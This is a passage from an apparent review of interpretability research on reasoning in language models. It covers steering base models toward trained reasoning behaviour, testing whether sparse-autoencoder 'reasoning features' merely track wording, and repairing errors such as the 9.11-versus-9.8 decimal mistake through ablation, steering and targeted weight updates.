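| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
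| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Recovery averaged 76% for the models trained with reinforcement learning. The paper gives 11% for the distilled models, but the four in the table average 8.5%, and the average reaches 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. The first version of the study, from October 2025, reported 91% for QwQ-32B on MATH500. The method has since changed in several ways, and the figure is now 14.3%.

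The three largest models make the fairest comparison because they all started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and score between 95% and 99% on MATH500. Steering closed about 60% of the gap to ORZ-32B but about 15% of the gap to the other two. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new abilities or changes existing ones.

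This is evidence for orchestration on a larger scale than single answers. Guided by ORZ-32B, with interventions at 11.5% of tokens, the base model improved from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K without any change to its weights. It must already have had most of what it needed to solve those extra problems. On the competition problems, however, guidance did not recover about half of the gain from training the 7B and 32B models.

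### How much did the thinking model give away?

The phrase "learn when" understates how much help the hybrid gets, because the thinking model processes every line of the solution and intervenes wherever it would have written something else. If the base model is about to write 105 where the thinking model would write 147, that difference already marks where the solution goes wrong. The steering may then only need to stop the base model from writing its first choice, and its second choice may well be right.

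Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors, used at a few tokens, can't carry enough information to dictate answers. But steering 6% of the tokens in a 500-token solution takes 30 interventions. If each uses one of ten vectors, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, far more than there are plausible answers to a school maths problem. The small number of vectors therefore doesn't rule out that they dictate answers, though this calculation doesn't show that they do.

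The researchers' control experiments are more informative. With ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the behaviour at random cut this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model worse than it was without steering. So both the vectors and the choice among them matter. Steering at random positions recovered −8% of the gap for the smaller model and 28% for the larger, so position matters too. But this doesn't show whether the useful positions are where the model should plan and check or where the base model is about to write a wrong number. Steering only where the models disagree about words, not digits or operators, would distinguish between these explanations.

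The low recovery for distilled models also has more than one possible explanation. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be too crude to reproduce what distillation taught. The distilled models' style may also differ more from the base model's, since their hybrids needed steering at 12% to 24% of tokens, compared with 5% to 12% for the ORZ models.

### What distillation adds

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, looked directly at what distillation had changed in a 7-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They put the base model's MLPs back in place and trained a set of extra features to supply whatever was missing:

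trained MLP output ≈ base MLP output + sum of extra features

Each extra feature represents, by construction, part of the change that training made. A language model sorted all 229,000 of them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% responded to technical content, and only 9% were obviously connected to reasoning behaviour, such as by making the word "Wait" more likely.

Without the extra features, the model showed little of its trained reasoning, even though it kept the trained attention heads. The changes to the MLPs were therefore necessary, which fits the view that distillation does more than teach timing. But an extra feature may only rescale or redirect something the base model's MLP already computed, so it need not be a new component.

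The features that looked most like reasoning affected accuracy less, relative to their effect on response length, than the ordinary language features did. Removing the reasoning-like features shortened the average response from 7,216 tokens to about 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Removing the ordinary language features lowered accuracy by almost as much (2.7 points) but shortened responses by only half as much.

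Hu and colleagues then traced why, in one case, the model was about to write "Wait" after correctly working out that an answer was 70. The word came mainly from features that promote hesitation and features active on the prompt's formatting. The answer contributed little, and none of the extra features seemed to be checking it. The trained part of the model appears to produce "Wait" automatically, though the base model's own MLPs may do some checking that this method can't detect.

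Removing the 5,623 features behind this habit cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of responses. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of 30 hard competition problems. Changing 50,000 random features had less effect on hesitation and length. A model can therefore acquire a distinct set of features for what looks like careful reasoning, even though it mostly doesn't need them to answer correctly.

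*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) also compared a base model with a reasoning model, using a crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models together to show which features they share. Most features were shared, but some of those that raised or lowered the chance of generating "wait" existed only in the reasoning model, so a reasoning model can share most of its features with the base model and still have a few new ones.

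### The same model with and without thinking

Researchers can also keep a model's weights fixed and switch its written reasoning on or off. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same distilled model. In NoThinking mode, they forced the model to leave its thinking section empty and go straight to the solution. They trained a separate SAE on layer 13 for each mode and looked at the 20 features with the largest total activation.

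With thinking, activity was concentrated in a few strong features. Feature 4416 accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones. It was active on trial calculations and on phrases such as "Wait, let's see". Without thinking, the strongest activations on easy problems came from four features. The main one, feature 10770, responded mostly to LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas.

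These results can't show how many features the two modes share, because each mode has its own SAE. The two modes also produce different text, with more conversational prose in the thinking section and more formulas in the solution, and this alone would make different features rank highest.

The researchers then suppressed the three strongest thinking features, one at a time, while the model was writing its thinking section.

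| Feature suppressed | Phrases such as "wait" and "let's see", per 1,000 tokens | LaTeX expressions, per 1,000 tokens | Boxed final answers retained | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34.17 | −40.28 | 0% | +454% |
| 4416 | −19.38 | −35.22 | 10% | +410% |
| 8893 | −4.33 | −29.54 | 0% | +107% |

Cheng and colleagues infer that the same features support both reasoning and mathematical formatting. If so, one couldn't separate a model's reasoning features from its formatting features. This matters for Sandoval's account of the decimal error, in which format features override numerical ones, because a feature that does both jobs would belong to both groups.

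A simpler explanation for these numbers, though, is that the model gets stuck repeating itself, as the much longer and less varied outputs suggest. It may then never reach the boxed answer, which comes at the end of a response, and its loops may contain few formulas. Suppressing one of the strongest features in a layer could cause this kind of breakdown whatever the feature represents. The researchers report neither accuracy nor the effect of suppressing other features of similar strength, so the experiment shows that the model needs these features to write normally, but not that they carry out reasoning.

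### Do "reasoning features" respond to reasoning?

As feature 4416 illustrates, a feature that is active on "Wait, let's see" may represent reconsidering a step or only those words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer, dataset and selection method. In each, they took up to 100 features that were much more active on reasoning text than on ordinary web text, a criterion many studies use to find "reasoning features".

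The first test inserted a few of the words most associated with a feature into web text that contained no reasoning, typically three tokens in a 64-token passage. In the 14 main configurations, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features, counting even small effects (an increase of at least 0.2 standard deviations). With a threshold of 0.8, conventionally considered a large effect, the range is 23% to 66%.

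The remaining features might respond to something deeper than individual words, so the researchers had the language model Gemini 3 Pro propose what each one detected and write counterexamples. Some counterexamples contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature, while others paraphrased reasoning and were meant to leave it inactive. One feature in Gemma-3-4B was highly active on a worked solution about a girl giving away stickers, and also on an account of somebody who "first comprehensively stocked the break room" and then organised the cables. When Gemini reworded the sticker solution without "First" and "I need to", the feature was almost inactive.

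None of the 248 features tested this way in the main configurations passed, and neither did any of the 126 tested in the others.

The test is strict because the language model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so a useful but imperfect feature could fail it. Some paraphrases also left out steps, so they may have contained less reasoning as well as different words. Ma and colleagues limit the conclusion to single features. Information about reasoning could still be spread over many features, none of which would pass the test alone.

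They also offer a mathematical reason to expect this outcome. Suppose an activation contains one strong direction for a cue word, plus a reasoning signal spread thinly over many other directions. In an SAE that penalises the size of its coefficients, a direction with original strength x ends up, in the idealised case, with the coefficient

z = x − t if x is above t, and 0 if x is between −t and t

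where t depends on the penalty. Let the cue have strength 3 and let the reasoning signal have the same total strength, spread at random over 100 directions, so that each has a typical size of 3 ÷ √100 = 0.3. With t = 1, the cue keeps a coefficient of 2. A reasoning direction survives only if it is more than three times its typical size, and in about nine activations out of ten, not one of the 100 does. The SAE would then list the word and lose the reasoning, even though both were equally strong. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. Real SAEs can learn directions that fit the data better than this simple model assumes, so the argument explains how the problem could arise without showing how large it is.

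The paper also reports a small steering test that strongly amplified three of the features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time. None of the three improved accuracy. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The paper describes the effects as minimal changes or losses, but the last two drops are not minimal. Steering a model strongly in almost any direction can damage it, though, so without a comparison with random directions these losses are weak evidence about what the features represent.

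### What this does to an overlap count

If many features respond to wording, a correct and an incorrect solution in the same style will share them whatever the model computed. Suppose that 14 of the 20 features on each list respond to wording and 6 to the computation. Two solutions would then share the following numbers of features:

| | Same computation | Different computation |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording | 20 (100%) | 14 (70%) |
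| Different wording | 6 (30%) | 0 (0%) |

Two solutions that differ completely in computation would have more than twice the feature overlap of two that differ only in wording. Using feature overlap to measure shared reasoning would therefore rank the two pairs in the wrong order.

This matters for Sandoval's count because his prompts ask the same question in nearly the same words. Ma and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B with the *Llama Scope* SAEs he used. At layer 16, inserting words activated 83% of the candidate features from a set of maths solutions and 67% of those from a set of general questions. These percentages don't apply to his top-20 lists, because Ma and colleagues had picked features that distinguish reasoning text from web text. But the results make it plausible that much of the overlap he found came from the wording.

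Differences in wording can also make overlap look too low. In six Gemma configurations, Ma and colleagues compared the 100 features that best identified reasoning in maths solutions with the 100 that best identified it in answers to general questions. The lists shared only 11 to 32 features. But the two datasets differ in vocabulary and style, so the small overlap may not mean that the models use separate machinery for the two kinds of reasoning.

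Features that separate good solutions from bad ones may have the same weakness. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compared solutions that a reward signal had sorted into classes and found small differences spread over many features. It interprets two features, one that responded to mathematical symbols and another that responded to words such as "think", "formula" and "must". The paper does not claim that either feature causes good reasoning.

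Comparing features is harder for long solutions because models usually pick each token partly at random. The same model can write a correct and an incorrect solution that begin with identical text, and the same features are active in both until the first token that differs. The error may have started with an unlucky random choice of that token, which no list of features could show. After that token, the features differ because they respond to different text.

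A better comparison would present each solution in two styles, such as conversational and terse, keeping the steps and any mistake the same. The researcher could then look for features that separate correct solutions from incorrect ones in either style. A feature that does so in only one style is probably tracking the wording, but one that does so in both would be worth removing to see whether the mistake disappears.

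The same doubt applies to steering. The vectors that Venhoff and colleagues trained might work by making the base model write a phrase such as "let me check", which then affects its later output like any other text in its context. Inserting fixed phrases at the same points, without adding the vectors, would test this. If that recovered as much of the gap, the base model would still have had the ability all along, but the written text would largely determine when the model used it.

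## Does heavy overlap make an error impossible to repair?

If a model uses the same components in correct and incorrect runs, there may be no separate faulty component to remove. Sandoval calls this "irremediable entanglement" and argues that removing the features behind the decimal error would also stop the model from answering correctly in any format. Because his layer-10 transplant repaired the error, he applies the claim only to smaller changes, such as removing or adjusting individual features and neurons.

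### Eight neurons that hardly differed

Sandoval did not try removing the shared SAE features. His evidence comes from eight MLP neurons, which he called the "Hijacker Circuit". He found them by searching the 129,024 neurons in layers 7 to 15 for those whose activation at the last token rose most in the failing format. He set all eight to the same value, from 0 down to −5 in steps of 0.25, and ran the model 20 times at each setting. He recorded how often the model still chose 9.11 and how often its answer was incoherent, but gives the results only as a graph.

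Entanglement is the claim that removing the parts behind the error would ruin correct runs. This experiment can't establish that, because he doesn't report removing these neurons from a correct run.

He also tried steering the eight neurons by adding to each one the difference between its correct and incorrect activations, multiplied by a strength from 0 to 10. A strength of 1 gives every neuron the value it had in the correct run, but no strength repaired the answer. He concludes that the model also needs the neurons behind the error to answer correctly, because most of these neurons had "nearly identical" activations in both runs.

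But he had picked these neurons because they differed most. If even the largest increases among 129,024 neurons were trivial, the cause of the error probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in attention heads or in small changes to thousands of neurons. The mismatch may also come from comparing different tokens, since the activations he lists are from the "9.11" tokens, not the last token. He also applies an inconsistent standard for a trivial difference, calling 0.064 meaningful for one neuron and 0.113 too small for another.

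A neuron that is equally active in both runs could be essential to the answer or irrelevant to it. Steering an irrelevant neuron would not fix the error either, so the failed attempt is not evidence of entanglement.

The Monitor result, however, suggests that adjusting neurons can repair some of these errors, even if the two runs share most of their features. Transluce, the research group behind that tool, turned down the September 11 and Bible-verse neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and cut its error rate by 21%. Sandoval, who reports this figure, doesn't specify whether it means 21 percentage points or 21% of the errors, which number pairs it covers, or what happened on other tasks.

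### Repairing a circuit that two tasks share

High overlap can even help researchers find a repair. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The model always got the John-and-Mary task right. The other task listed three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one of them. The model always named a colour from the list but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

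The circuits for the two tasks shared 25 of 32 attention heads, or 78%. Of the other seven, four were only in the John-and-Mary circuit and three only in the colour circuit, so the 78% appears to be a Jaccard index. By comparison, only 17% to 22% of the components in a circuit for completing date ranges were also in these two circuits.

In both tasks, "mover" heads copy a word from the prompt into the answer. In the John-and-Mary task, three "inhibition" heads keep the mover heads from attending to the repeated name, and a "negative mover" head lowers that name's logit directly. These four heads were also active in the colour task, but they didn't help. The inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, and the negative mover attended mostly to the first token of the prompt.

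Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, where they should attend if the colour task works like the John-and-Mary task.

| Heads redirected | Accuracy on the colour task |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Redirecting all four heads fixed about 441 of the 504 errors in 1,000 prompts and caused no new ones. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer's lead roughly tripled, though the researchers had not changed them directly. So the heads that had copied the wrong colour were working properly but lacked a useful signal. Zhang and colleagues studied similar errors in GPT-2 small, where altered signals made the usual name-copying heads write the wrong name.

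This is more a demonstration than a usable repair, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so directing it to both wrong answers comes close to supplying the right one. The 78% overlap is also between two tasks, not between a correct and an incorrect run of the same task.

Repairs that target particular heads may also be hard to transfer to larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many still had similar functions.

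### Removing a component that both runs use

Whether removing a shared component is safe depends on how much it contributes in each run. If the right answer leads by L and the component contributes c to that lead, removing the component changes the lead to L − c. The repair succeeds if L − c is above zero in both runs. The table shows two made-up components, A and B, each active in both runs.

| Component and run | Lead before | Component's contribution | Lead after removal | Lead if other components make up 70% of the change |
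|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct run | +4 | +1 | +3 | +3.7 |
| A, incorrect run | −1 | −3 | +2 | −0.1 |
| B, correct run | +4 | +5 | −1 | +2.5 |
| B, incorrect run | −1 | −3 | +2 | −0.1 |

Removing either A or B fixes the error, but removing B also ruins the correct run, which is what Sandoval's argument predicts. Removing A leaves the correct run intact, even though feature overlap is the same in both cases.

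The last column allows for self-repair, in which other components make up for a removed one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. In the example, strong compensation hides the difference between A and B, because removing A or B neither fixes the error nor ruins the correct run. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence about what a component does.

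Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single heads in seven models, using

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

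Perhaps 30% of this compensation came from the step that rescales the residual stream before the model produces its logits. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Self-repair can therefore happen even if no other head or neuron responds to the removal.

#### Components that were already pushing back

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components responsible for self-repair are usually active before an ablation, rather than idle backups that switch on after it. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct answer.

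The researchers varied the signal from these neurons in steps, on a scale called λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal activation, and at λ = −1 it has the activation it would have for a matching statement with the opposite verdict. Between these values, the contribution of another component was close to a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × λ

Of the 81 tested components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so they supported the right verdict more as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of λ predicted those at two values in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. A backup component that switched on only after the main signal had weakened by a certain amount would not follow a straight line.

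Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of them that compensate may not be typical. Compensation may also take more than one form. In the John-and-Mary task, McDougall and colleagues found some heads that had no large negative effect in normal runs but began to contribute after an ablation.

The λ scale shows how extreme Sandoval's ablations were. At the "9.11" tokens, one of his eight neurons had an activation of 0.18 in the chat format and 0.12 in the simple format. If those values are λ = 1 and λ = −1, setting the neuron to 0 is λ = −5, and setting it to −5 is about λ = −172. None of his ablations gave this neuron the value it had in the correct run, and values this far outside the normal range could disrupt the output regardless of the neuron's normal role.

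#### Removing thousands of units at once

Removing more of a model, with the parts chosen by their effect on the answer, has repaired many errors. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched for individual rows of the MLP weight matrices that they could remove to correct a model's mistakes on school maths problems without affecting problems it already solved. They first chose rows whose removal made corrected solutions more likely, then refined the choice by having the model generate its own solutions and rewarding good ones. Finally, they restored any rows they didn't need to remove.

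For each of ten types of error, removing less than 1% of the rows was enough to raise accuracy to between 76% and 95%. These are four of the ten:

| Model and error type | Original problems | Same removal on reworded problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, dynamic state tracking | 1% → 91% | 17% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiplicative increments | 0% → 91% | 0% → 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scale conversion | 36% → 92% | 35% → 53% |
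| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, percentage risk | 6% → 95% | 26% → 92% |

The figures for the original problems overstate the repair, because four fifths of those problems were in the training set. On reworded problems, the average gain was 46 percentage points in Llama but only 15 in Qwen. So in Qwen especially, much of the repair seems to have depended on the original wording.

In Llama, 0.6% of the rows is about 6,300 rows, compared with Sandoval's eight neurons. Liu and colleagues also chose the rows by testing the model without them, so their search accounted for any compensation.

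The choice of rows mattered. When the researchers started from equally large random sets of rows and optimised them in the same way, average accuracy was 0% to 13.5% on problems where their method reached 90% to 95%.

Still, the chosen rows may not be a separate error circuit. A search over about a million rows may find a combination whose removal pushes the model towards a better method, even if those rows did not cause the original error. Activating the rows in runs that would otherwise succeed would help to tell these possibilities apart.

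### Amplifying, copying and steering

High overlap can make amplification easier because the components that favour the right answer may already be active in the incorrect run, as in Rai and colleagues' repair of the parentheses errors. But amplification is limited because the same component may favour a wrong answer on other prompts.

Overlap does not prevent copying either, because a transplant replaces the activations of shared components without changing the components themselves. The practical problem is that a transplant needs a correct donor run. In the decimal study, anyone who had the simple-format run already had the right answer. Someone without an answer key would have to know in advance which format was more reliable, and could then just use that format. Transplants are therefore more useful for locating an error than for repairing a model in everyday use.

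Steering can use activations from other examples of the task, so it doesn't always need a matching donor. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, naming a country's capital and translating a word. Models usually do these tasks better with a few worked examples in the prompt, and the paper measured how much of that benefit a steering vector could provide without the examples.

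A function vector is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on prompts with examples, and the researchers add it to the residual stream in the new run. A task vector is the residual stream at one layer of a prompt with examples, and it replaces the residual stream in the new run. The table shows the share of model-and-task combinations in which each method reached a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five examples.

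| Fraction of five-example accuracy | Function vector, standard settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The figures in the two right-hand columns are optimistic because the researchers picked the best settings for each model and task after seeing the results. The best layer varied widely. Some model-task pairs needed only a few heads. For naming capitals in Mistral-7B, however, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads.

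Da Silva and colleagues tested word tasks, not reasoning errors, so their results don't show how often a repair would fail. But they show that a method can work well in one model and badly in another for reasons unrelated to the overlap between correct and incorrect runs. They found no consistent explanation in the models' size or design. Sandoval's finding that only layer 10 works may therefore be specific to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even if it holds for more number pairs.

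Steering also has a limit that overlap doesn't measure. A fixed vector makes the same change in every run, including correct ones. If it raises the score of 9.8 by 2 relative to 9.11, it repairs runs where 9.8 trails by 1, but it also makes the model choose 9.8 where 9.11 is the right answer and leads by 1. To repair comparisons in general, the vector has to change how the model compares numbers, not just favour one answer.

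### Changing the weights

A change to the weights can affect a shared component differently in each run. A neuron computes its activation from w · x, the sum of the numbers in the residual stream x, each multiplied by a weight in w. To change this sum by an amount d in the incorrect run and leave it alone in the correct one, we need a change Δw such that

Δw · x(correct) = 0 and Δw · x(incorrect) = d

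Such a change exists unless one residual stream is an exact multiple of the other, so a repair isn't ruled out even if the two runs use exactly the same neurons. It is harder to protect everything else the model does. Every other token at which the neuron must stay the same adds another equation the change must satisfy, and in Llama-3.1-8B a neuron has only 4,096 of these weights to adjust.

In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested small weight updates on school maths problems. For each problem, they collected a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model and looked for the token that decided the outcome. For one problem, Gemma-2-9B wrote "6 girls were absent, but" and then reached the right answer if the next word was "the" and a wrong one if it was "no".

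They then searched for heads and neurons whose outputs, when doubled, shifted the model towards the better token, and trained only the weights of those components. As a control, they ran the same training on every component. They also compared the results with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

| Model | Original accuracy | Selected components trained | Any component trained | LoRA |
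|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

The selected components made up only 0.17% to 1.59% of the total, but selecting them helped little because training any component worked about as well. The choice of token mattered more. Training on the first token where the two solutions differed, instead of the token that decided the outcome, reduced the gain in Gemma-2-2B from 11.4 percentage points to 2.9.

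Limiting the update didn't clearly protect other abilities either. On tests of general knowledge and truthfulness, the largest loss was 0.6 percentage points, whether the researchers trained only the selected components or let any component change. So these models can learn to avoid some errors with little measured harm, even if nobody has identified the faulty components. However, the problems used to test the repair had the same templates as the training problems, with different details, so it is unclear how well the repair carries over to new kinds of problem.

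Liu and colleagues also trained the rows they had found instead of removing them. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 80% to 91% in Qwen3-8B and from 73% to 77% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. LoRA raised Qwen's accuracy to 88% but reduced Llama's to 50%. A drop that large suggests poor LoRA training settings, so the advantage over LoRA in Llama is weak evidence that choosing the rows carefully helps.

### How much damage is acceptable?

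A repair can fix most of a model's errors and still make the model worse. If the error rate is e, the repair fixes a fraction f of the errors and it breaks a fraction b of the right answers, then

change in accuracy = e × f − (1 − e) × b

Suppose a repair fixes half of the errors and makes 5% of the right answers wrong. A model that starts at 80% accuracy gains 10 points and loses 4, so it improves by 6 points. A model that starts at 95% gains 2.5 points and loses 4.75, so its accuracy falls by 2.25 points. Reporting only the share of errors repaired would not show this difference.

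Liu and colleagues provide an example of how misleading that share can be. Their repair mostly fixed the particular questions it was trained on. It raised accuracy from 0% to 81% on a set of medical questions that Llama had answered wrongly, but accuracy stayed at 59% on the broader medical benchmark from which they drew those questions. Average accuracy on eight other benchmarks fell from 62.4% to 59.8%.

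Repairs can also interfere with one another. When Liu and colleagues repaired five types of maths error in sequence, later repairs lowered accuracy on an earlier type by at most 8 percentage points. That is encouraging for a few repairs, but such losses could add up over dozens.

For the decimal error, the best check for side effects would be to ask questions where 9.11 does come after 9.8, such as questions about software versions, dates and Bible verses. Turning down neurons for dates or verses could fix the decimal comparison but damage these answers. A good test would also include new decimal pairs in both orders, and a comparison with turning down the same number of random, equally active neurons. If turning down the chosen neurons fixed many decimal errors and left the other answers intact, the error would be repairable at the level of neurons, however many features the correct and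 incorrect runs shared.
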